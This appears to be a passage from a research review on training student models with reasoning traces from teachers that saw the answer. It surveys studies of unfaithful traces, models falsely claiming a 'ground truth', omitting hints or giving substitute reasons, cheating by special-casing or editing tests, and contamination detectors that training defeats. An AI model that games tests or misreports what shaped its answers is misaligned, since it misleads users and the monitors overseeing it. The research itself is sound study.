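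Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues used RL to further train the model for cave-like mazes, which had first learned from correct traces. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended only on the path, so RL didn't penalize errors in the trace.

Invented traces can also misrepresent how they were produced. *RECAST* prompts a model for "the reasoning process that I went through", although that model didn't solve the problem. In one prompt, Goncharov and colleagues give the teacher the correct option, request "natural uncertainty" and self-correction, and add, "Do not state or imply that the answer was given to you." A student might learn useful habits of checking from such text, but it might also learn to describe a process that never took place, a problem of honesty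 that accuracy scores don't measure.

Wang also describes a variant that would make a solution's origin even harder to trace. Qwen3.8-Max receives the generated reasoning and writes the answer itself, so the student trains only on text from Qwen models. Wang reports, without figures, that this works about as well, and says it removes "the provenance question". But the generator writes its reasoning from another company's answer, so the solution can still come from that company's model even though the dataset contains none of that model's text.

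## Does the student learn to misreport how it reached an answer?

Retrieved solutions often misrepresent where their answers came from, so a student trained on them might learn to misreport its own work. This misreporting can take different forms. If the student guesses the remainder of 7^100 and then writes a calculation that leads to its guess, the trace is unfaithful. If it writes "the answer key gives 9" when it has no answer key, it makes a false statement about its evidence. That statement isn't necessarily an attempt to deceive, because a model can copy a sentence from its training data without aiming to mislead the reader.

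A faithful trace can contain a false statement. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a trace faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the trace rather than around it. A student that invents an answer key and then relies on it nearly meets this definition, because the invented key does lead to the answer.

### A phrase copied from the teacher

The clearest evidence concerns false statements. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to diagnose rare diseases from published case reports. Their teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They gave the teacher each patient's history and the correct diagnosis, and told it not to use the diagnosis explicitly until the end of its reasoning. They then fine-tuned the Qwen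 model to produce the teacher's 18,388 traces from the histories alone.

The teacher often referred to the diagnosis in its prompt. One 18-year-old patient had mild weakness in the face and palate, and leg muscles that tired when swimming. The teacher listed signs of nemaline myopathy, a muscle disease, then wrote, "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". "Ground truth" is the usual term for the reference answer in a dataset.

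Singh and colleagues tested the student on 2,000 new cases, eight for each of 250 diseases, without showing it the diagnoses. It wrote a "ground truth is" phrase in 33.9% of them. In 89.1% of those cases it named the wrong disease, and 74.5% of the time it then gave that wrong disease as its diagnosis. The teacher never wrote the phrase when it worked on the same cases without the diagnosis, so the student almost certainly learned it from the traces.

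They also trained a second student on the same traces after a program had deleted every phrase of this kind. This student wrote the phrase in only 3 of the 2,000 cases. The table shows how often each model gave the right diagnosis, with the cases grouped by what the first student wrote:

| What the first student wrote | Cases | First student | Student with filtered traces | Teacher without the diagnosis |
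|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1,322 | 20.5% | 21.9% | 17.9% |
| Phrase with the right disease | 74 | 77.0% | 50.0% | 29.7% |
| Phrase with the wrong disease | 604 | 2.7% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| All cases | 2,000 | 17.2% | 19.6% | 15.5% |

Most of the difference between 20.5% and 2.7%, which Singh and colleagues describe as a collapse in accuracy, probably doesn't come from the phrase. The other two models also did badly on the 604 cases, so these were harder, and the group includes only cases where the first student named a wrong disease. A fairer comparison uses all 678 cases with the phrase. By calculation from the table, the first student was right in 10.8% of them and the second in 14.9%, so the phrase may lower accuracy by about four percentage points where it appears.

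Deleting the phrase raised overall accuracy by 2.4 points, and only the student trained on filtered traces beat the teacher by a statistically significant margin. But all these scores are low, since a simple text search that matched each case to the most similar one on file got 39.4% right, twice as many as the best model. Singh and colleagues trained each student only once. Their program searched for only one family of phrases, so the first student may have referred to a nonexistent reference answer in more than 33.9% of cases.

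"I think the ground truth is" could be the student's odd way of introducing a guess, but a doctor who read it might reasonably assume that the student had access to a confirmed diagnosis, which it didn't. The experiment therefore shows that a student can learn to make false statements about its evidence. It isn't evidence of intent, since copying the teacher's wording explains the result.

### Remembered answers and invented facts

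A model can also misstate its evidence by presenting something it remembers as the content of a document. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, tested for this with questions about scientific papers. For each question, they edited the one fact in the paper that determines the answer, along with any other mentions of it. A model that relies on the paper should then change its answer. They counted a case as *evidence bypass* if the model answered correctly when given the original paper and gave the same answer after the edit.

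Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the student. In on-policy distillation, a larger Qwen model scored the student's own attempts, much as in self-distillation but with a separate teacher. An evaluator blind to the training method also checked which of the student's claims the paper supported.

| Training | Correct on original papers | Correct on edited papers | Evidence bypass | Supported claims |
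|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| Teacher's traces with right answers | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| The same, with the key passage shown to the teacher | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% | 76.0% |

Ordinary distillation made the student better at answering questions about the original papers but less responsive to what the papers contained. Memory probably explains much of this. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the untrained student favored the original answer without seeing the paper. Distillation increased bypass by about 5 points where this preference was weakest and about 20 points where it was strongest.

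The teacher in the ordinary version had no special access to the answer, so students can develop this problem without retrieved solutions. Showing the teacher the passage that contains the answer improved all four measures. The student can find the same passage in its own copy of the paper, so this result fits Robert and Qader's rule that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it.

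RL can also make a model more likely to recall facts it invented. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six Qwen and OLMo models on questions about stories and general knowledge, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. In their illustration, a trace correctly names Mount Everest but also places it in Arizona, and the reward strengthens both statements.

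Atmakuru and Goyal extracted false statements from traces with correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question. The options were the false statement and three plausible alternatives. They put these questions to versions of the model saved during training, and gave each false statement h a memorization score,

m(h) = [1/(T − p)] Σⱼ a(Mⱼ, h) − a(Mₚ, h),

where Mₚ is the last version before training on the trace, the sum runs over the later versions from p + 1 to T, and a is 1 if the model picks the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. If a model doesn't pick the statement before training on the trace but picks it in four of the five later versions, the score is 0.8.

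The average score was 4.83 percentage points for false statements in the rewarded traces and 0.17 for similar statements about questions that the models never trained on. The increase is modest, but it appeared in all six models and on both kinds of question. False facts were also common, occurring in between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the traces. Other results make the problem harder to dismiss:

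- Models memorized false statements that they later retracted in the same trace about as strongly as those they left standing.
- Memorization was strongest for questions that the model rarely answered correctly, perhaps because RL gives a rare success more weight.
- When one option was "None of the above", which was correct, models chose it 7.23 points less often after training on the false statement.

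Picking a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal partly address this by showing that the models also assigned the statements a higher probability when given only the original question.

The false statements came from the models' own attempts, so the study doesn't test retrieved solutions directly. However, a correctness filter has the same weakness as the reward, because it accepts any text that accompanies a right answer. If a teacher invents a symptom to justify a known diagnosis, a student may well learn the invented symptom as a medical fact. Repeating it later would be an error rather than concealment, because the student would have learned no more accurate version.

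### Do models admit what influenced them?

Researchers usually test disclosure by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended a 2025 experiment by Anthropic to 12 open models. Young reports that in the original experiment, when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

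Young used 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints cited a Stanford professor's opinion, some cited an answer the model had supposedly given before, and others cited an answer key accessed without permission. Models switched to the answer in a written hint in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the answer key most often, at 79.4%, and their supposed earlier answer least often, at 35.5%.

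These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgment is measured. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to judge models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, it found acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 53.9%. A keyword search would count a trace that mentions the professor and then claims to reach the answer independently, but a stricter judge might not. R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier rate, and Young suggests that this is partly because the hints were more explicit.

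Models mention hints much less often in their final answers (about 28.6% on average, by keyword search) than in their reasoning (about 87.5%). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its final answers. This gap alone doesn't show that the models were hiding anything, because a final answer is often short and leaves out most of the reasoning, though Young interprets the gap as suppression. A related analysis, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that in 11.8% of the cases in which a model followed a hint, it didn't acknowledge the hint in either its reasoning or its final answer.

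Researchers disagree about whether a trace is unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint the model used. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace may be incomplete without being false, because it has to compress a complicated computation into a few sentences. They tested three small models and found that at least 80% of the traces behind answers that the hint had changed did not mention it. When they replaced each of these traces with three dots, the model's answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, so some of the traces influenced the answer even though they omitted the hint.

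Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. With 16 samples, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor's opinion rose to almost 90% for a small Gemma model, but it stayed below 50% for two Llama models. More samples made little difference when the hint was a tag in the question's formatting or a mark beside an option.

The fact that a trace omits a hint doesn't prove that the whole trace is false. But if the answer came from the hint, the trace leaves out what a reader needs to know to find the answer's source. Even if one of 16 traces would mention the hint, that is little help to a reader who sees only one of the other 15.

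Asking the model afterwards may work even less well. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted text into models' reasoning on tasks such as listing the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. An extreme insertion gave the model's hatred of humans as the reason to avoid Einstein, while a plausible one cited the misuse of his name by pseudoscientific groups. Without an insertion, the models included the expected name more than 99% of the time. Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the name was missing.

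| Model | Still gave the name, extreme reason | Disclosed the extreme reason | Still gave the name, plausible reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The models usually gave another reason, such as wanting a list with more varied fields. They seem to have been asked the question after every list, including those that still contained the name, which would make some disclosure rates too low. This matters most for R1 with a plausible reason, where more than two-fifths of the lists still had the name. It can't explain the very low rates for extreme reasons.

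This experiment comes closest to evidence of intent. Hao and colleagues report that activity patterns associated with sycophancy and deception became strong while the models gave their substitute explanations. This shows a resemblance to other deceptive text, but it doesn't establish that a model was trying to mislead anyone. A model might also leave out "I hate humans" only because it was trained to avoid hateful language, which would fit the finding that models disclosed plausible reasons more often.

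These tests show that models often fail to report what influenced them, but none of the tests varied how a model was trained. The large differences between the models Young tested could come from their training data, and Wang and colleagues found that post-hoc explanations were more common in models distilled from R1. But the models also differ in developer, design and size, so the tests can't show whether training on retrieved solutions makes models worse at disclosing what influenced them.

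### Traces that consider a shortcut

Two experiments varied the training data, but they measured cheating, not disclosure. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), GPT-4o-mini received programming tasks in which one visible test was wrong. A model could pass that test only by adding a special case for it. When a system prompt encouraged this, the model did it 28% of the time.

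The researchers discarded every solution with such a special case and checked the remaining data by hand. They then removed the encouraging prompt and trained GPT-4o-mini on the 146 honest solutions. On new tasks, the trained model cheated significantly more often than before training. When they left the prompt in during training, cheating became less common.

The reasoning traces probably caused much of the effect. Half of them mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one trace, the model planned to return the wrong number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but the code it then wrote correctly returns the largest of three numbers.

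The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often before training. Even in those two models, training without the prompt left more cheating than training with it. The researchers didn't train a model on the code alone, which would have shown how much the reasoning contributed.

Developers who use STaR likewise delete the hint before storing a trace. In both cases, even a perfect check of the outcome does not remove the missing text's influence on the reasoning. The programming experiment suggests that a student can pick up that influence, but whether the student would also learn to conceal it is a separate question.

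Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that a very small share of dishonest solutions in training data can be enough to make a model start cheating. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle with two files, one for the solution and one for the test, and a model can edit both. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions. The researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, for example by making the test always return "True".

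Models fine-tuned on this data almost never cheated at first. During later RL, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%, although neither learned to cheat when Khalifa and colleagues applied RL without the fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat. When Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it almost always changed the test, whereas a smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat through RL alone changed the puzzle's target number. The data seems to have taught both a willingness to cheat and a particular way of doing it.

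### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have trained a model on retrieved solutions and then measured whether it discloses how it reached its answers. The claim that such training makes models less honest in general is therefore an inference. The rare-disease study supports it for one phrase, and the programming experiments show that filtering traces by outcome can leave hidden influences on them in place.

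Another reason to doubt the inference is that when developers delete the hint from the stored prompt, the student never trains on an example in which a hint is present and the trace doesn't mention it. It learns to explain answers whose source isn't in the prompt. This might make it present guesses as derivations, but it won't necessarily make it omit a hint that a user supplies. Tests that only check whether the student mentions a hint could therefore miss the effect.

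Researchers could start with Lee and colleagues' two students, because they differ only in whether the teacher saw the answers. They could give both students hints, and also ask them after each problem whether they had calculated the result or guessed it. To check the reply, researchers could stop the trace before the calculation and see whether the model already favored its final answer.

Students trained on agent records that omit the searches need a different test, and one used in *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) would fit. A model receives a request that requires an outside tool, such as a request for today's weather, but has no tool or only irrelevant ones. If it reports a result anyway, it has invented it. Running this test on students trained on records with and without the searches would show whether removing the searches teaches a model to claim work it hasn't done.

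### What this means for people who read traces

Many people and systems already rely on reasoning traces. A doctor may read one to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, and a monitoring model may scan thousands for signs of misconduct. If the student has learned to write plausible explanations better than accurate ones, its traces can mislead these readers even if it doesn't intend to.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* reports that Qwen3-8B answered medical exam questions more accurately after training on a stronger model's traces, but made more errors in its reasoning. Its accuracy, taking the most common of 64 answers, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, while the share of reasoning steps that a judge model marked as wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. Other judges found smaller increases, some below 8 percentage points. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source found errors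 in 27.4% of the original model's steps, 40.7% of the student's and 2.4% of the teacher's.

The overall amount of hedging in the student's traces didn't reveal the decline, so doctors reading them would get little warning from the tone. The audit measured false medical statements, not whether the steps had produced the answers, but a false statement about a drug or a symptom is dangerous for a doctor whether or not the step containing it led to the answer. The decline didn't occur in every model, as the steps of a weaker one, Mistral-7B, improved after the same kind of training.

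Traces remain useful for oversight despite these problems. The text that Hao and colleagues inserted changed most of the models' lists, so the reasoning clearly affected the output. In Young's tests, a monitor that read the reasoning would have found some mention of the hint in most cases, while one that read only final answers would have missed more than half. The original trace is therefore a better guide than a summary or the model's later explanation.

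A retrieved solution in the training data creates a harder problem because the student may be guessing, with no hint or search to mention. A monitor can see the guess if the student states it early, as Lee and colleagues' answer-shown student often did, but if the student learns to put the guess at the end, the trace looks like an ordinary derivation.

Cleaning the training data can make a student's wrong answers harder for a reader to spot. In the rare-disease study, the first student was right about half as often when its trace contained the phrase "ground truth is", so the phrase was a useful warning. The student trained on filtered traces didn't use the phrase, but it was still less accurate on the cases where the first student had. It also corrected itself 0.15 times per response, compared with 0.83 for the first student, and used fewer than half as many expressions of uncertainty. Its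 diagnoses were slightly better, but more than 80% were still wrong, and its traces gave a reader fewer signs of this.

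## How can retrieved solutions be detected?

A phrase such as "ground truth is" reveals a retrieved solution, but most retrieved solutions contain nothing so obvious. If the answer was in the teacher model's prompt, an auditor with access to the model can remove the answer, run the model again and compare the two outputs.

### Three measures of dependence on the answer

Peng and colleagues use the term anchoring for a trace's dependence on an answer its writer could see, and they measure it in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the overlap in words between the trace R and the answer A:

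Σ idf(w) · min(n_R(w), n_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) · n_A(w).

The sums run over the answer's content words that do not occur in the question. The counts n_R(w) and n_A(w) are the number of times word w occurs in the trace and in the answer, and idf(w) gives rare words more weight. The score is 1 if the trace contains all of these words as often as the answer does.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer reduces the model's uncertainty while it writes. Uncertainty here is the entropy H of the model's probabilities for the next token. It is zero when the model is certain and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely. The score is the average drop in entropy when the answer is added to the prompt,

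(1/|R|) Σₜ [H(next token | Q, R₍<t₎) − H(next token | Q, A, R₍<t₎)],

where Q is the question and R₍<t₎ is the trace up to position t. Suppose a trace has three tokens, with entropies of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.4 bits without the answer and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 bits with it. The drops are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the score is 0.63 bits. Real traces are long, so Peng and colleagues sample only five positions in each, from 10% to 90% of the way through.

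Probabilistic anchoring measures how well the trace predicts the answer. Let ℓ(A | C) be the average log₂ probability per token that a model assigns to the answer given text C. The score is

[ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / −ℓ(A | Q),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the answer averages −4 bits per token given only the question and −1 bit once the model has also read the trace, the score is 3/4, or 0.75. The trace has removed three-quarters of the surprise.

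### Why the scores need a blind reference

A sound derivation also scores high on probabilistic anchoring, because it is supposed to lead to its answer. A model that can only guess the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13 gives 9 a probability of about 1/13, or −3.7 bits. After a complete derivation, it gives 9 a probability near 1, and the anchoring score is close to 1. The flawed trace that opens with "The remainder should be 9" scores about the same.

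Trajectory anchoring separates these two traces better. In the derivation, the earlier steps already determine the final 9, so adding it to the prompt changes little. In the flawed trace, the model has to name a number before doing any work, so its uncertainty at that point falls from about 3.7 bits to almost zero when the answer is added to the prompt.

For all three measures, a score means little without the scores of traces that the same model wrote for similar questions without the answer. Peng and colleagues collected such traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The table compares their average scores, multiplied by 100, with those of four methods that show the model the answer:

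| Measure | Answer-blind traces | Median of four answer-shown methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical anchoring | 5.7 | 12.8 |
| Trajectory anchoring | 2.3 | 33.1 |
| Probabilistic anchoring | 0.3 | 5.6 |

Trajectory anchoring shows the clearest difference. Probabilistic anchoring scores are low because the questions were open-ended requests with long answers, whose exact wording no trace can predict.

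Individual traces are harder to classify than these averages suggest. Peng and colleagues divided traces into four zones by whether their trajectory and probabilistic scores were above or below a midpoint. They labeled the zone where both scores were low "authentic reasoning". It contained 38.0% of the traces from plain reverse generation, although the model had seen the answer every time. The midpoint is the median score of the four methods that show the model the answer, so the label means only that a trace depends on the answer less than is typical for those methods.

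An earlier version of the work shows how a measure without a blind comparison can mislead. That version scored the shape of a trace's uncertainty curve, on the theory that rationalized text is too even overall but jumps sharply between steps. Firmly telling the model not to reveal the answer raised the score from 55.9 to 58.4, which suggested that its traces had become more dependent on the answer. When Peng and colleagues recalculated the scores relative to blind traces, the increase almost disappeared (10.88 against 11.53), and a milder instruction lowered the score slightly. The old measure also tended to vary with trace length, so they replaced it with trajectory anchoring.

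### Can a model judge tell?

Peng and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge 500 traces from each of several methods. In one pass, a judge saw only the question and the trace, and rated whether the trace could stand on its own as a derivation. In another, it also saw the answer and rated how much the trace seemed to depend on it.

| How the teacher wrote the traces | Stands alone (Claude) | Stands alone (GPT) | Driven by answer (Claude) | Driven by answer (GPT) |
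|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reverse generation | 4.38 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 4.48 |
| Told not to reveal the answer early | 4.44 | 3.69 | 3.59 | 4.38 |
| Trained to outline its reasoning first | 4.74 | 4.41 | 2.70 | 3.04 |

Both judges preferred the outlined traces, which also have lower anchoring scores, so the judges' assessments match the measures on the largest difference. They differ on the instruction to hide the answer, which raised trajectory anchoring, while Claude's assessments showed practically no change and GPT-5.4's showed a slight improvement.

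The teacher had the answer for every trace in this comparison, so the ratings show that judges can rank answer-shown traces but don't establish whether judges can tell them from answer-blind ones. The absolute ratings aren't much help either, since GPT-5.4 rated plain traces almost a full point more dependent on the answer than Claude did. As with judges of agent trajectories, a developer would need examples of known origin to measure how often the ratings are wrong.

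### Predicting harm from a small sample

A developer choosing a teacher may not need to classify every trace, because the rise in a model's answer-first rate when it sees the answer predicts how much accuracy a student will lose. Across the eight reasoning models that Lee and colleagues tested, the correlation between this rise and the loss on MATH-500 was 0.96. A straight line through their eight results has a slope of about 1.06, so each extra point in the answer-first rate went with roughly one point of lost accuracy. For four of the models, Lee and colleagues recorded a prediction before they evaluated the trained students:

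| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Predicted loss | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 24.4 | 29.8 |
| Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 17.4 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 7.5 | 8.8 |

The four predictions ranked the models correctly, though all were too low. They are more convincing than the correlation alone because Lee and colleagues could not adjust them to fit the results. Models with higher original scores also tended to lose more accuracy, but the correlation was still 0.91 after controlling for original score.

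However, eight models are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. All the results come from mathematics problems in the same test setup. The excluded model, Phi-4-reasoning, had the largest rise in answer-first rate, at 45.5 points. The line predicted a loss of 47.4 points for it, but without a usable result, it is unknown whether the relationship holds for a rise that large.

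The answer-first rate is much less useful for judging single traces. Lee and colleagues' rates imply that in a dataset with equal numbers of answer-shown and answer-blind traces, only 64% of traces with an early answer would be answer-shown. Looking only at the first 5% of the reasoning raises this to 76%, but misses more than half of the answer-shown traces. Comparing two traces for the same problem works better, because the answer-shown trace stated the answer earlier in about 75% of pairs.

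### Was the question in the training data?

An auditor often has a finished model and a list of questions but not the training traces. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this situation that estimates whether a model was distilled on a given question, using only the question and the probabilities the model assigns to its own response.

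They noticed that a distilled model writes with more certainty when it has trained on the question. Their score, Token Probability Deviation, measures how far the probabilities of the generated tokens fall below a reference value τ:

S = (1/E) Σᵢ max(0, τ − pᵢ)^α.

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token the model writes, the sum covers the first 300 tokens, and E is the number of those tokens with a probability below τ. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1 and α to 0.6. Four tokens with probabilities of 1, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.9 give a score of 0.13, while four with probabilities of 1, 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.32. The lower score suggests the model has seen the question.

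The evaluation used Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on 80% of the questions in a distillation dataset, with the other 20% kept as unseen questions. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that the method correctly ranks a random seen question against a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Distilled model | S1 dataset | LIMO dataset | S1.1 dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.855 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
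| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.870 | 0.671 | 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.918 | 0.728 | 0.649 |

Older tests, which use the probability the model assigns to the question itself, scored close to 0.5 on all three datasets. Token Probability Deviation is a clear improvement, but it works well only on S1. Its best result was with the 32B model, where it identified 47% of the seen questions and wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen ones. At those rates, if a tenth of an auditor's questions had been in the training data, about 84% of the flagged questions would be real matches. With the S1.1 figures, the test would be of little use for individual questions.

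A developer could run this test on a teacher that is itself a distilled model, to see which questions it might have memorized. A match would suggest that the teacher retrieved its solution but wouldn't prove it, because a model can train on a question and still work out the answer when asked again. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method is weaker at detecting pretraining data, which is likely to include questions from forums and contests.

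### How training hides the evidence

A model's later training can weaken these signals. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on six mathematics and science benchmarks. They trained models on half of each benchmark's questions, with traces from a stronger model, and checked whether the detectors could tell those questions from the rest.

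In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on ordinary reasoning data mixed with the benchmark questions. This contamination raised its average accuracy from 38.4% to 47.2%. Even then, five of the ten detectors tested had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.56. Three detectors that use the probabilities of the model's responses averaged 0.73, and LiRA, which also requires access to data similar to the training set, reached 0.89.

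Wang and colleagues then trained the contaminated model further with RL on clean questions, and all ten detectors got worse. The average score of the three probability-based detectors fell to 0.58, and LiRA's fell to 0.80. The model still kept most of the benefit of the contamination, scoring 45.6% on the benchmarks, 5 points above a clean model that had received the same RL.

Forgetting is therefore an unlikely explanation, and further fine-tuning on clean data also didn't hide the contamination. Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a common feature of RL methods that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The AUC of a detector based on average token probability fell by 0.14 with clipping and by 0.02 without it. Their theory is that clipped updates make the model's confidence on unseen questions catch up with its confidence on seen ones.

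In the other experiment, they started with models that could already reason at length and fine-tuned them on the benchmark questions as a last step. The average accuracy of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1 rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but almost all the detectors performed close to chance. The model had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same type, so its confidence no longer indicated which questions it had trained on.

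A teacher model that passes a contamination test may still have been trained on the questions. This is especially likely if its developer used RL after fine-tuning, which is common for reasoning models.

### Tracing a student's sentences

Detection can also start from a trained student's output. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) traced sentences in distilled models' answers back to the teacher or the original student. They ran each answer through three models (the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it) and calculated the probability each model assigned to every sentence. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, which keeps long sentences from scoring low just because they are long.

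The classification uses two thresholds, α for differences too small to matter and β for large ones:

- If all three probabilities are within α of each other, the sentence is *shared*.
- Otherwise, if the teacher's probability exceeds the original student's by more than β, it is a *teacher sentence*.
- If the original student's probability exceeds the teacher's by more than β, it is a *student sentence*.
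- In the remaining cases, the sentence is *boosted*: the teacher and the original student rate it about equally, but distillation has changed its probability, usually upward.

On AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the models analyze the question and plan. Traces written by a model that was shown the answer also tend to state it there, so a student model may be especially likely to learn to state the answer early.

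But Liu and colleagues' method could misclassify the clearest known sign of retrieved training data. The teacher in the rare-disease study wrote "ground truth is" only when its prompt included the diagnosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentence with this phrase has a probability of 0.02 for the original student, 0.03 for the teacher without the diagnosis and 0.50 for the distilled student. The method would classify the sentence as boosted, as if distillation had strengthened a habit the student already had. Running the teacher again with the diagnosis in its prompt might give 0.60 and reveal the phrase's source. The method doesn't include this comparison, but it would be a natural way to look for habits learned from traces whose teacher was shown the answer.

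### Why memorized answers are the hardest to find

An auditor can delete an answer from the prompt to get a version of the teacher that doesn't have it, but no such version exists when the answer is stored in the weights. Measures of anchoring can then give the wrong result. A teacher that has memorized the answer is equally confident in it whether or not the prompt includes it, so a trace written from memory has a trajectory anchoring score near zero, as a good derivation does.

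Probabilistic anchoring fails for a similar reason. If the teacher gives the answer a probability of 95% before reading any trace, the trace can reduce the answer's surprisal by at most 0.07 bits. The high starting probability is a clue that the solution was retrieved, but a model will also be confident about an easy question it has never seen.

One way to detect retrieved solutions is to alter the problem so that a remembered answer becomes wrong. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) did this with GSM8K word problems in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*. They left each story and the structure of its solution unchanged, but gave the arithmetic symbols new meanings, stated in the prompt. For example, a plus sign might mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2". They trained models to write each solution as a graph of operations that a program can execute, followed by a final answer.

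When the program executed Qwen3-4B's graphs, 44.3% gave the correct result under the new rules. Only 0.2% of the answers the model stated were correct, but 42.0% matched the original GSM8K answers. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model recalled those answers from memory.

The result has another plausible explanation. Ordinary arithmetic on the correct graph also gives the original answer, so Qwen3-4B may have worked out the structure of the problem, ignored the new rules and calculated as usual. That would explain why the two percentages are close. Checking how often the model gave the original answer when its graph was wrong would help distinguish the explanations, since ordinary arithmetic on a wrong graph would rarely produce that answer.

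A better alteration, such as replacing 7^100 with 7^101, changes the problem's answer but not its rules. If the model fails the altered problem, that is evidence that it recalled the original answer, but success doesn't rule out recall, because a model that can derive such answers may still have recalled the original one.

A teacher can't have memorized problems published after its training data was collected. Wu and colleagues relied on this when they tested Qwen2.5 with truncated questions. A developer could likewise compare a teacher's answer-first rate on old and new problems of similar difficulty. The comparison would estimate how often the teacher retrieves its answers from a source, but wouldn't identify which traces contain retrieved answers.

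Auditors can also compare the teacher with a model that can't have seen the material. Senatorov and colleagues used CoDeC, a test that places other examples from the same dataset before a question. If the model then assigns the question a lower probability, the test counts the question as memorized. For GSM8K, it flagged 28.2% of questions with Qwen3-4B and 1.3% with Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose training data predates both benchmarks discussed here. For MATH, the figures were 45.9% and 14.9%. Pythia can't have memorized MATH, so its 14.9% indicates how many false alarms to expect.

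### An invalid step is not proof of retrieval

A wrong step followed by the right answer can be a sign of retrieval, because the step can't explain how the writer reached the answer. It isn't proof, because models make such errors even when they have no answer to retrieve. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained a small model from scratch on iGSM, a program that generates word problems about quantities that depend on each other. Each problem comes with a full map of these dependencies, so another program can check every step of a trace.

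The training traces were all valid and contained no unnecessary steps. The problems needed at most 15 operations, and the test included harder ones, with 4,096 new problems at each level:

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

The test problems were newly generated and the prompts contained no answers, so the model could not have memorized the answers or been shown them. The training data also had no invalid traces to imitate. The errors appeared as the problems grew longer than those the model had trained on.

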